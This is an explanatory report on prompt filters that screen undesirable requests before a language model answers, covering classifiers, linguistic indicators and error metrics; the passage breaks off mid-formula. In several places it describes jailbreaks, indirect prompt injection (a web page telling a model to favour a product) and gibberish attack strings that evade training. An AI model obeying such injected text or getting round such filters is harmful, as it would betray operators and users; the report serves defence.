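# Filtering undesirable prompts before a language model answers: trained classifiers and linguistic indicators

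## What a prompt filter decides before the model answers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. The user's text is the prompt, and the model's continuation is the response. Most operators, the companies or institutions that run a service based on an LLM, do not want it to answer everything. They write a policy on what it should not answer, and a prompt that falls under this policy is an undesirable prompt. A prompt filter, also called an input guardrail or input guard, checks each prompt on arrival and decides whether it reaches the model.

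Take an operator whose policy forbids help with damaging other people's property, and three prompts that might arrive:

(a) "Write a script that deletes every file on my neighbour's laptop"

(b) "Write a script that deletes every temporary file on my laptop"

(c) "Explain why a script deleted every file on my laptop"

Only prompt (a) breaks the policy. Prompt (b) asks for routine cleanup, and (c) probably comes from someone who has just lost their files. Yet all three mention a script, deletion, files and a laptop, and (a) and (b) open with the same six words.

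### Where the filter sits

The filter gives the prompt a score, a number that is higher the more likely the prompt is to be undesirable, and compares it with a threshold. At or above the threshold the filter acts, usually by returning a refusal. Below it, the prompt goes on to the model. If x is the prompt, s(x) its score, t the threshold and M(x) the model's response, then:

output(x) = refusal, if s(x) ≥ t

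output(x) = M(x), if s(x) < t

*GUARD-SLM* (2026), a defence for small language models, uses the same gate but with a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score. A verdict of 1 stops the process before the model generates any text. A gate also needs a rule for when no verdict arrives. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks programmers' prompts to AI coding assistants for confidential data, blocks the prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds or returns something unreadable, on the grounds that a leak is irreversible and a false alarm is merely annoying. An operator with a different policy could reasonably let the prompt through instead.

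Developers can also intervene at points other than the prompt. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023) listed three ways to filter out undesirable text, none of which is a prompt filter: further training that discourages it, separate classifiers that check the output and make the model start again, and extra instructions placed ahead of the user's prompt. By late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) treated checks on inputs, on the model's internal computations and on outputs as established safeguards that developers add to what they did in training.

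Training a model to refuse changes the model. In one common method, people rate the model's responses, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated highly. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for a model to show it reliably in real use. The training can also reduce the model's general ability. Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on safe and unsafe requests paired with suitable responses. Unsafe responses on their test prompts fell from 50% to 3%, but the model's score on a general knowledge exam also fell. When they asked the original model only to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, it flagged 84% of the unsafe test prompts and only about 2% of the exam questions. At least in that model, recognising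 an undesirable prompt and declining to answer it are separate abilities, so a filter can use the model's ability to recognise such prompts even when the model fails to refuse them.

A check on the output can judge what the model actually wrote, but the model has to write it first. In *SoK*, a survey of such safeguards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note that this can add delay. A prompt filter saves the operator the work of generating a response, but it has to judge the request without knowing what the response would be. The exchange classifier in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* addresses this gap by judging the response together with the prompt.

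Many operators use several of these safeguards together. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its training taught it to refuse. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak against a filtered model as successful only if the filter lets the prompt through and the model then produces the harmful response. If a filter misses 10% of undesirable prompts and the model without a filter would answer half of all such prompts, then 5% succeed, provided that the two failures are independent, which is a large assumption. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer got through several layers. However, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), which describes a small classifier for such attacks, states that elaborate prompts that get past a model's training tend to be easier for the classifier to detect. Both can be true, since an attacker who does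 not know about the filter has no reason to write prompts that evade it.

Putting a filter in front of a model also adds the filter's mistakes on acceptable prompts to the model's own. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested this with a filter called Jev and prompts from XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts contain alarming words. Jev blocked 24 of the safe prompts, and the model itself refused another three.

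### What counts as undesirable

Whether a prompt is undesirable depends on the operator's policy. An operator worried only about leaked company secrets, the concern behind *PolicyGuard*, would have no reason to block prompt (a). Products differ in how much of the policy the operator writes. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Vertex AI platform supplies four harm categories (hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material) and lets the customer set how strictly to block each, while OpenAI's toolkit for building agents provides a framework for input checks and leaves the rules to the developer. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* describes an approach between these two, in which the operator defines up to 20 topics in ordinary words, such as "seeking financial advice", a classifier scores each prompt against every topic description, and the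 operator sets the score at which to block.

A prompt's topic is not enough to establish whether it breaks a policy, though. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly released prompt filter, uses a written set of rules with 29 policies on harmful content, each of which also lists the most closely related legitimate uses. The arson policy, for instance, lists fire investigation, because investigators and arsonists use much the same vocabulary. The filter outputs only a verdict and a category. The application around it determines whether to block the prompt, log it, ask for clarification or pass it to a human reviewer, and this choice may well differ between a consumer chatbot and a research laboratory.

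Prompt (a) is a plain harmful request, one that openly asks for something the policy forbids. A jailbreak may contain the same request but adds an attempt to get around the model's training, and that attempt is often the more conspicuous part of the text. In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or a document. In Meta's example, the user asks only for a search, but a website contains a sentence telling the model to recommend one product over all others. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection and classes jailbreaks as attacks that the user makes directly. Meta reserves "injection" for commands that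 look out of place in the material, which separates the two problems more clearly.

Off-topic prompts need not be harmful. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi built filters for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. Asking what kind of disorder ADHD is would be acceptable elsewhere, but this operator pays for the model to answer each question, and people could use the chatbot as a free general assistant. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) goes further by starting from a description of an AI agent's purpose. Its filter admits requests within that purpose and can turn away the rest, malicious or not.

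A filter built for one of these problems can miss most cases of another, so an operator who reads that a filter "detects malicious prompts" still has to find out which kinds. Meta's classifier has the labels "injection", "jailbreak" and "benign", and any text that is neither an injection nor a jailbreak counts as benign. Prompt (a) doesn't try to override anything, so its correct label is benign. A filter built to detect policy violations can in turn miss jailbreaks. Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a policy. Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran it on unsafe prompts from a collection in which about half of the instructions involve jailbreaks, and it flagged only 56% of those prompts. Both kinds of filter miss off-topic prompts. Rzepka and colleagues observe that general moderation tools look for well-known toxic categories and do not check whether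 a question belongs to the chatbot's domain. Their own filter should reject (a), (b) and (c).

### Labelled examples or named indicators

Filters classify prompts in two main ways. The first, model-based classification, uses a classifier trained on a large number of prompts that people or other models have labelled undesirable or acceptable. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so nobody has to specify which features of the text matter. The trained classifier then takes the text of each new prompt as input. Wang and colleagues sort filters by their underlying method and put those that use a language model to analyse the text in a separate class, noting that they cost more to run. This report still counts guard models as model-based, because they too are trained on examples.

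Indicator-based classification uses features that a person has chosen. An indicator is one measurable feature of a prompt, such as an imperative verb, a topic or a function that appears in a piece of code. The filter measures the indicators and combines them, using either hand-written rules or weights learned from data. Both approaches can therefore involve learning, but they differ in whether a person chose the features. For the example policy, an operator might choose three indicators: a request for code, a deletion, and property that belongs to someone else. A rule requiring all three would flag (a). It would pass (b), because the laptop is the user's own, and (c), because it asks for an explanation and doesn't mention anyone else's property. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes filters that work this way. They look for known phrases, patterns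 and features of the prompt's structure, turn the findings into a threat score, and block or clean up the prompt when the score passes a threshold.

The amount of labelled material that model-based classification needs depends heavily on the task. Rzepka and colleagues trained their export control filters on 86 on-topic questions and 86 others. *HaloGuard 1.0*, which separates harmful from harmless prompts under 29 policies and in 46 languages, drew on a collection of 1,259,451 prompts. Indic

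ators can be used without labelled prompts if the rules are hand-written, though an operator would still want some to test the rules on. Somebody must also be able to say in advance what an undesirable prompt looks like. Wang and colleagues find rules fast and easy to inspect but weak against attacks that match no known pattern. They expect trained classifiers to handle new attacks better but to require data and computing power.

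Rzepka and colleagues hold that keyword filters rarely block acceptable prompts and mostly err by letting paraphrases through, whereas *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes much needless blocking to reliance on keywords. Both are probably right about different lists. A list of slurs will rarely block an acceptable question, but a filter that reacts to "deletes" and "deleted" blocks (b) and (c) along with (a).

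An operator can use both approaches together. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) first compares a request with patterns typical of harmless questions and admits it if it matches. Otherwise, it rejects the request if either a hand-written rule or a trained attack classifier flags it. Because the harmless patterns are checked first, a request that matches one is admitted even if the classifier would have flagged it.

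### Counting the mistakes

A filter can fail by passing an undesirable prompt or by flagging an acceptable one, and a single figure rarely captures both. Suppose a test with 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are undesirable, gives these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of undesirable prompts that the filter flags, here 90/100, or 90%. Some authors instead report the false negative rate, the share of undesirable prompts that the filter misses, which is 10%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable prompts that the filter flags, here 45/900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are undesirable, here 90/135, or about 67%. A third of the flagged prompts are therefore acceptable, even though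 the filter flags only 5% of all acceptable prompts.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 94.5% in this test. That sounds excellent until one notices that a filter which never flags anything would score 90%. F1 avoids this problem by combining precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is about 0.77. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so flagging everything cannot give a filter a high F1. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* reached an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 over seven test sets, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%.

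Precision and F1 depend on the mix of prompts as well as on the filter. On XSTest, Jev blocked 181 unsafe prompts and 24 safe ones, a precision of 88%. Adding the 517 prompts it blocked from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, raises the same filter's precision to 97%. Precision falls in live traffic, where the base rate (the share of incoming prompts that are undesirable) is usually far lower than in a test set. Meta reports recall, the false positive rate and AUC for its classifier because none of these depends on the base rate.

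AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well the scores rank prompts, without a chosen threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen undesirable prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a crude filter scores (a) and (b) at 0.7 each and (c) at 0.4, then (a) ties with (b) and beats (c), so the AUC is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. With this filter, any threshold that stops (a) also stops (b).

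AUC measures how well a classifier's scores rank undesirable prompts above acceptable ones, so a high AUC does not guarantee good results at the threshold in use. On jailbreaks from a source outside its training data, Meta's classifier had an AUC of 0.975, a recall of 97.5% and a false positive rate of 3.9%. On instructions hidden in documents, its AUC was almost the same, at 0.966, but its recall was only 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 1.0%.

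## Measuring a prompt: words, parts of speech, topics and code

Some indicators require only a list of words, others require a program that analyses grammar or code, and perplexity requires a separate language model. The three example prompts are a hard test for all of them, because an indicator can help a filter block (a) but allow (b) and (c) only if its value for (a) differs from its values for the other two.

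### Words and word sequences

The simplest measurement is to count how often each word occurs and ignore the order. Prompts (a) and (b) have 11 words each and share ten of them, so their counts are almost identical.

Raw counts also give a lot of weight to words like "a" and "on", which occur in nearly every prompt. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this by means of a reference collection of texts:

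tfidf(w, d) = tf(w, d) × ln(N / df(w))

Here tf(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in text d, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df(w) is the number of those texts that contain w. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of ln(1) = 0. Software packages add small constants or rescale the result, but the principle is the same. If the three prompts are the whole collection, each word gets this weight:

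| Words | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, script, every, file, on, my, laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| write, that, deletes | 0.41 | 0.41 | absent |
| neighbour's | 1.10 | absent | absent |
| temporary | absent | 1.10 | absent |
| explain, why, deleted | absent | absent | 1.10 |

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two such lists of numbers, u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

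For word counts and weights, the similarity runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts with the same proportions. Texts (a) and (b) have a similarity of 0.91 on raw counts. On TF-IDF weights it falls to 0.29, because most of the words they share have a weight of zero.

TF-IDF gives a high weight to "neighbour's", the word that makes (a) undesirable. But it gives "temporary" the same weight in (b), because it measures how unusual a word is, not how harmful it is. A person or a learning algorithm still has to decide which unusual words indicate an undesirable prompt.

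Much also depends on how the filter prepares the text. Lemmatising, which reduces each word to its dictionary form, turns "deletes" and "deleted" into "delete", so the filter recognises a deletion in all three prompts. But lemmatising also removes the past tense, one of the few signs that (c) describes something that already happened. Many systems also drop very common words before counting, and most lists of such words include "my", even though it marks the laptop in (b) as the user's own.

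Counting n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, restores some of the word order. The pair "my laptop" occurs in (b) and (c) but not in (a), where "neighbour's" separates the two words, so a filter could use the pair as a sign of ownership. Longer sequences are more specific, but (a) and (b) still share five of their nine three-word sequences.

*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 129 public collections of prompts and examines seven in detail, partly by counting sequences of three to five words. Some of the most common sequences reflect what people ask for, such as "the most likely diagnosis" in a medical collection, while others reflect how the collection was put together. In Self-Instruct, which a language model largely generated, some frequent sequences come from the typing exercise about the quick brown fox. The word with the highest TF-IDF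 weight there is "output", which comes from the collection's instruction format. A filter trained on such a collection could easily learn the format along with the content.

Word weights can work very well when undesirable prompts resemble one another. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) used TF-IDF weights to detect known types of jailbreak and reached an AUC of 0.987, close to the 0.997 of a small language model they trained for the task. Prompt (a) is harder to detect because it uses the vocabulary of ordinary computer maintenance.

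### Parts of speech and grammatical relations

Word counts also don't record who does what. "Write a script that stops my neighbour from deleting files on my laptop" mentions a script, a deletion and a neighbour, just as (a) does, but the user is asking for protection.

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on, and a filter can use the share of each label as an indicator. In (a), 4 of 12 units are nouns (taggers split "neighbour's" in two), compared with 3 of 11 in (b) and 3 of 10 in (c). Each prompt has two verbs and opens with an imperative. None of this helps much to tell the prompts apart, and one more adjective would change the shares by about as much as the prompts differ now.

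A dependency parser does more. It links each word to the word on which it depends and labels the link, for instance as subject, object or possessor. In (a), "script" is the object of "write", and the clause with "deletes" hangs from "script", so the script does the deleting. "Neighbour" is the possessor of "laptop". From a correct parse, a filter can extract the following:

| Prompt | Request | Who or what deletes | What they delete | Owner of the laptop |
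|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | write a script | the script | every file | the neighbour |
| (b) | write a script | the script | every temporary file | the user |
| (c) | explain an event | a script | every file | the user |
| Protection from the neighbour | write a script | the neighbour | files | the user |

Only (a) is a request for a script that deletes something belonging to someone other than the user. Of the indicators that apply to these prompts, grammatical relations come closest to the policy's distinction.

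They depend on a correct parse, however, and prompts are often fragments, headings or pasted material. Zhang and colleagues used spaCy, a free language-processing package. It marked about 6% of the links as unresolved in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but under 1% in dolly-15k, a dataset written by a software company's employees. Real traffic probably looks more like ShareGPT. Users also phrase requests as questions or statements, which contain no imperative, and they may mention the owner of a laptop several sentences before the request. The filter then needs another program to work out what a later "it" or "their" refers to, which can introduce more mistakes.

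Researchers have also tried using grammar to detect jailbreaks. An early example, *Prompter Says* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2024), took a linguistic approach to understanding and detecting them. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) places it among the methods that treat sentence structure and phrasing as signs of an adversarial prompt. It is plausible that jailbreaks show such signs, since someone who is trying to change a model's behaviour has to address the model and give it instructions about itself, but a plain harmful request like (a) has the same grammar as any other request.

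The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes a larger test of grammatical indicators. They took 3,000 prompts from their seven collections and 3,000 ordinary texts, drawn equally from blogs, Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit, and trained small neural networks to tell the prompts from the ordinary texts. One network received only 63 numbers for each text: the shares of 18 parts of speech and 45 kinds of grammatical link. Others received TF-IDF weights or a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They trained on four fifths of the texts, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been tested.

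| Features | How many | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 18 | 78.9% |
| Grammatical links | 45 | 79.3% |
| Parts of speech and links | 63 | 82.2% |
| TF-IDF weights | 5,000 | 84.8% |
| Sentence embedding | 384 | 90.0% |
| All of these | 5,447 | 90.3% |

Computing the 63 grammatical features took 3.0 milliseconds per text on an ordinary processor (CPU), while the embeddings took 5.7 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU). Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the features reach over 91% of the embeddings' F1. The gap looks wider in error rates, since the features misjudge about 18% of texts and the embeddings 10%. Users who wait seconds for a response would hardly notice the 2.7 milliseconds saved, but doing without a GPU could matter a good deal to the operator.

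Zhang and colleagues use "prompt filtering" to mean distinguishing prompts from other text, not undesirable prompts from acceptable ones. A perfect classifier of this kind would give (a), (b) and (c) the same answer, because all three are prompts. The best grammatical network relied most on features that set requests apart from prose, such as subjects, pronouns and the whitespace around lists and code. The test does not show whether these features would also separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the 82% does not estimate how accurately a filter would identify undesirable prompts. The test does show that a filter can measure grammar quickly and with little computation.

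The same features also vary with the writer. Zhang and colleagues warn that a classifier based on them may penalise people who learned English as a second language or who use assistive technology, and advise against using these features as the only detector.

### Topics, alone and together

A topic indicator records what a prompt is about. The crudest version checks the prompt against a list of words for each topic. A filter can also compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and a topic description, or use a classifier trained on examples of the topic.

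A prompt's relevance to a topic can be scored by degree. Nguyen and colleagues used medical relevance as one of their indicators for messages on a platform where medical students practise on simulated patients. Six people rated each of 2,302 messages as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant, and the researchers converted these ratings to 1, 2 and 3 and averaged them. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the average from the text. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 0.46, nearly a quarter of the distance between irrelevant and relevant. This is accurate enough to distinguish irrelevant messages from relevant ones, but leaves plenty of doubt about those in between.

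A filter recognises a topic more reliably when the examples define that topic well. With sentence embeddings, the survey's networks sorted prompts into business, medicine, coding, finance and creative writing with an average F1 of 97%. When the researchers trained on one collection for each topic and tested on another, the average F1 fell to 74%, where guessing would give 20%. Creative writing did worst, with a recall of 20%. One of its two collections consisted of story premises and the other of general writing instructions, so the label covered two rather different kinds of prompt.

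All three example prompts are about deleting files, so that topic alone cannot single out (a), and plenty of harmless prompts mention a neighbour's belongings. Topic co-occurrence, the presence in one prompt of topics that matter only together, is more informative. If p₁(x) is the score of prompt x for file deletion and p₂(x) its score for other people's property, a simple measure is the lower of the two:

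co(x) = min(p₁(x), p₂(x))

Suppose the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 for (a), 0.9 and 0.1 for (b), and 0.8 and 0.1 for (c). Then co(x) is 0.8 for (a) and 0.1 for the others. The average would give (b) 0.5, only because its deletion score is high.

Labelled prompts can show which pairs of topics deserve this treatment. In a hypothetical collection, 170 prompts concern deletion but not other people's property, and two of these are undesirable. Another 270 concern other people's property but not deletion, and six are undesirable. Of the 30 prompts that concern both, 24 (80%) are undesirable, even though prompts that concern only one of the topics are nearly always harmless. The 80% is a rough figure because it is based on only 30 prompts, and rarer pairs would provide even less data.

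Co-occurrence does not show how the topics are related. The request for protection from the neighbour contains both topics and would score about as high as (a). In a long prompt, the two topics may appear in unrelated paragraphs. A filter can partly correct for this by requiring them to appear in the same sentence.

Even when the relation between a prompt's topics is clear, it may not show whether the prompt is harmful. *Summary the Savior* (Rahman and Harris, 2025) discusses requests for fiction about crime, such as a story in which a fake charity serves as cover for something illegal. Fiction and crime occur together in such a prompt, as they do in detective novels. Rahman and Harris therefore added a class for ambiguous prompts to the usual harmful and harmless ones. Topic indicators can probably identify these ambiguous prompts, but they cannot determine which of them are harmful.

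### Code structure

Prompts (a) and (b) ask for a script and (c) asks about one, but none of them contains code, so every indicator of code structure is zero for all three. This is a serious limitation for a filter on a coding assistant, because a user can ask for a destructive program without including any code.

The measurements become possible when a user pastes a program, as the author of (c) might do with the script that went wrong. The filter first has to find the code. Many users put a line of three backticks before and after it. Where they don't, the filter can look for indentation, brackets and programming keywords. It then identifies the programming language and runs a parser for that language, which converts the code into a syntax tree. Each loop, condition and function call becomes a node of the tree, and whatever it contains hangs below it. Suppose the script, in simplified form,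 was meant to be:

```
for f in list_files(folder):
    if is_temporary(f):
        delete(f)
```

The loop, which goes through the files in a folder, is at the top of the tree. The condition is below it, and the call to `delete` is below the condition. A filter can record that the code calls `delete` inside a loop and that a condition guards the call. Removing the second line would barely change the word counts, but it would clearly change the tree by putting the call directly below the loop. The script would then delete every file in the folder.

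But the person who wrote (c) would paste exactly the version without the condition to find out what happened. The tree describes the code, and the filter still needs the surrounding sentences to determine whether the user wants it written, explained or repaired. Parsing is also difficult in practice because people paste incomplete snippets and mix code with prose. Many parsers reject a program with a single error, although error-tolerant ones recover part of the tree. A list of dangerous functions is never complete, because different functions can have the same effect.

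Ordinary language tools can also detect code, though more crudely. Zhang and colleagues found that whitespace and words unknown to spaCy helped identify prompts about coding. But spaCy tags medical abbreviations, stock symbols and function names alike as unknown, so a high share of unknown words indicates technical material of some kind, not necessarily code.

Raihan, Erdachew and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGuard*, built a filter for programming courses that classifies prompts as irrelevant, relevant and safe, or relevant but unsafe. Drawing on two experienced instructors and the academic integrity rules in 18 course syllabi, they divided the unsafe prompts into 20 subcategories. These include requests for complete solutions to graded work and requests for code that destroys data or gets around security controls. Read literally, these rules make a prompt on course material unsafe if it asks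 for code that can delete data. In a course that covers scripting, (b) would therefore be unsafe as well as (a).

The dataset has 8,000 prompts. The 3,000 irrelevant prompts come from general collections of instructions, from which Raihan and colleagues removed every prompt with programming terms. Another 3,000 are safe prompts from collections of programming tasks. Two language models wrote the 2,000 unsafe prompts, 100 for each subcategory. Students checked a sample of 1,000 prompts by hand for the test set and found that 23 of the 250 supposedly unsafe prompts were safe.

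PromptShield, a small language model the team trained on the other prompts, reached an F1 of 0.93 on this test set. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.64 when its instructions included one example of each category, and Llama Guard scored 0.60. Two simple classifiers using TF-IDF weights scored 0.47 and 0.41, and random guessing scored 0.33.

The gap probably overstates PromptShield's advantage. Each category came from its own sources, and the irrelevant prompts had their programming vocabulary removed, so PromptShield may have partly learned to recognise a prompt's source. The low TF-IDF scores are also weak evidence against word weights, because Raihan and colleagues state that they used the training prompts only for PromptShield, and it is unclear what the TF-IDF classifiers were trained on.

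The 0.93 is also not evidence for code structure, because PromptShield treats code as ordinary text and builds no syntax tree. It also cuts each prompt off after 128 sub-words (words or pieces of words), which a pasted program quickly exceeds. None of these studies isolates the contribution of code structure. Testing whether it catches undesirable prompts that the words alone would miss would require running the same filter with and without it.

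Even simple measurements become unreliable when a prompt contains code or markup. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) ran two existing text tools on 407 system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. PromptLint checks prompts against fixed rules, and textstat measures readability. PromptLint's count of long sentences agreed only weakly with textstat's measure of sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.20 (1 would mean that the tools ranked the prompts identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated). According to the paper, the tools split lists, code and XML (a format that encloses text in named tags) differently.

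If two tools split the same text into different sentences, then sentence counts, average sentence lengths and any requirement that two topics share a sentence depend on the choice of tool. The problem would not arise for (a), (b) or (c), which are much shorter and less heavily formatted than system prompts, but it does arise when a user pastes a configuration file. An operator who replaces one text tool with another should therefore expect some indicators to change and test the filter again.

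PromptLint also has a rule for passwords and other secrets left in a prompt. It flagged 4 of the 407 files, but all four contained only instructions for handling such secrets.

A filter can instead measure a prompt's layout. Patsakis and colleagues stripped the natural language from each prompt and kept a skeleton of tags, headings, code blocks and lists. Similarity between skeletons was almost unrelated to similarity in meaning (a correlation of 0.04), so layout carries information that the words do not. But prompts with identical skeletons can contain entirely different requests.

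### Length and perplexity

Length is the indicator that takes the least computation to measure. Developers usually count it in tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a language model divides text. The three example prompts have 10 or 11 words each and would have roughly as many tokens, so length doesn't separate them.

Prompt length looked more promising for the early jailbreaks. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as the other prompts, and they grew longer over the year. The prompts people share are presumably longer than the average question to a chatbot, so the contrast may have been greater in everyday traffic.

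Length would still have been a poor filter. The averages differ only by a factor of 1.5, so the two groups could overlap a great deal, and any prompt that includes a pasted contract or a long program can easily exceed 555 tokens. Meaning did not separate the groups cleanly either. When Shen and colleagues compared sentence embeddings, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which ask the model to play a character, a common strategy in jailbreaks too. These figures describe jailbreaks from 2023 and are a poor guide to the prompts a filter receives today.

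Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, its perplexity is:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

The sum runs over all n tokens, and p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as if each token were picked at random from 20 equally likely ones. Adding ten random tokens, each with a probability of 1/20,000, to an 11-token prompt with a perplexity of 20 raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 537.

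This makes perplexity a good indicator for one kind of attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters that disrupts the model's training and attaches it to a request. Such strings usually look like gibberish. Rahman and Harris call perplexity filtering attack-specific because it detects little besides nonsensical text. The role-play jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection are mostly fluent prose, which has low perplexity.

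Prompts (a), (b) and (c) are fluent as well. Their perplexities would differ slightly, depending on whether the model assigns a lower probability to "neighbour's" after "my" than to "temporary" after "every", but this difference is unrelated to harm. Serial numbers, misspellings and languages that the model predicts poorly all raise the perplexity, even in harmless text. Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it, so a threshold chosen for one model does not carry over to another. Because perplexity is an average, a short stretch of gibberish affects it less in a long prompt. A filter can compensate by computing the perplexity of each short stretch separately, but this causes more false alarms on prompts that contain a single serial number.

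## Combining indicators into a decision to block

A filter must combine its measured indicators into a single score or verdict, using hand-written rules or learned weights.

### Rules and points written by hand

A blocklist combines its entries with OR, so the filter blocks any prompt that contains at least one listed word or phrase. A new entry can only add to the prompts that the filter blocks, so it can raise both recall and the false positive rate. Fifty entries that each match 0.1% of acceptable prompts would together block nearly 5% of them if the matches were independent.

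Combining indicators with AND has the opposite effect. A rule that requires all three indicators from the example policy blocks only (a), but it misses a prompt that contains all three if the filter fails to detect even one. If the filter detects each indicator 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it detects all three in only 73% of the prompts that contain them.

A point score is more flexible. Suppose the operator gives one point for a request to create something, two for file deletion and two for another person's device, and blocks at five points. Prompt (a) scores 5, (b) scores 3 and (c) scores 2. Lowering the threshold to four would also block requests that mention deletion and someone else's device without asking for anything to be created. The operator can adjust the points by hand, but with dozens of indicators the effects of a change are hard to predict.

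In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a filter that looked for keywords such as "ignore" and "secret", repeated words and a few structural patterns, and blocked a prompt when it found enough of them. They later dropped the filter, which needed little computation and was easy to inspect but blocked harmless prompts that contained common keywords and missed newer attacks with different wording. They kept hand-written patterns for the narrower task of finding things like system commands and invisible characters. That is probably a better use for them, because there are far fewer ways to write a system command than to express an intention.

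### Weights learned from labelled prompts

Logistic regression also adds up points, but it learns them from data:

z(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(x)))

Here xᵢ is the value of indicator i, wᵢ is its weight, and the bias b determines the score of a prompt with no indicators. The second formula converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the labels of the training prompts as probable as possible.

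The following weights are assumed, not learned. Each indicator is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the table shows what it adds to the sum:

| | Weight | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Request to create something | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| File deletion | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Another person's device | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion and another person's device together | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
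| Sum z | | 2 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Score s | | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The last weight is for an interaction term, the product of two indicators, which is 1 only if both are present. Without this term, (a) can keep the same score only if the separate weights are larger. Splitting the 2.5 evenly between the weights for deletion and another person's device leaves (a) at 0.88, but raises (b) to 0.44 and (c) to 0.22. Harmless requests to delete files would then score higher because a few people want to delete someone else's.

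The size of the interaction can be estimated from labelled prompts. In the hypothetical collection from the discussion of topic co-occurrence, about 1.2% of prompts on deletion alone were undesirable, 2.2% of those on other people's property alone, and 80% of those on both. Suppose that 1% of prompts on neither topic are undesirable. Adding to z multiplies the odds, so if the two topics had only their separate effects, the model would predict that about 2.6% of prompts on both are undesirable. Raising that to 80% takes an interaction weight of about 5.

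However, someone has to choose which pairs of indicators get a term. A hundred indicators form 4,950 pairs, and most will occur together too rarely to estimate their combined effect.

The interaction term also doesn't help when the indicators don't capture the missing information. Suppose the neighbour is about to sell the laptop and has asked the user to wipe it. The request is still for a script, involves deletion and concerns another person's device, so the score is still 0.88. The operator could add a negatively weighted indicator for stated permission, but the filter could not check whether the statement is true.

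Naive Bayes gets its weights by counting. For each indicator, it compares how common the indicator is among undesirable and acceptable training prompts, and then multiplies the ratios:

odds(undesirable) = prior odds × Π P(xᵢ | undesirable) / P(xᵢ | acceptable)

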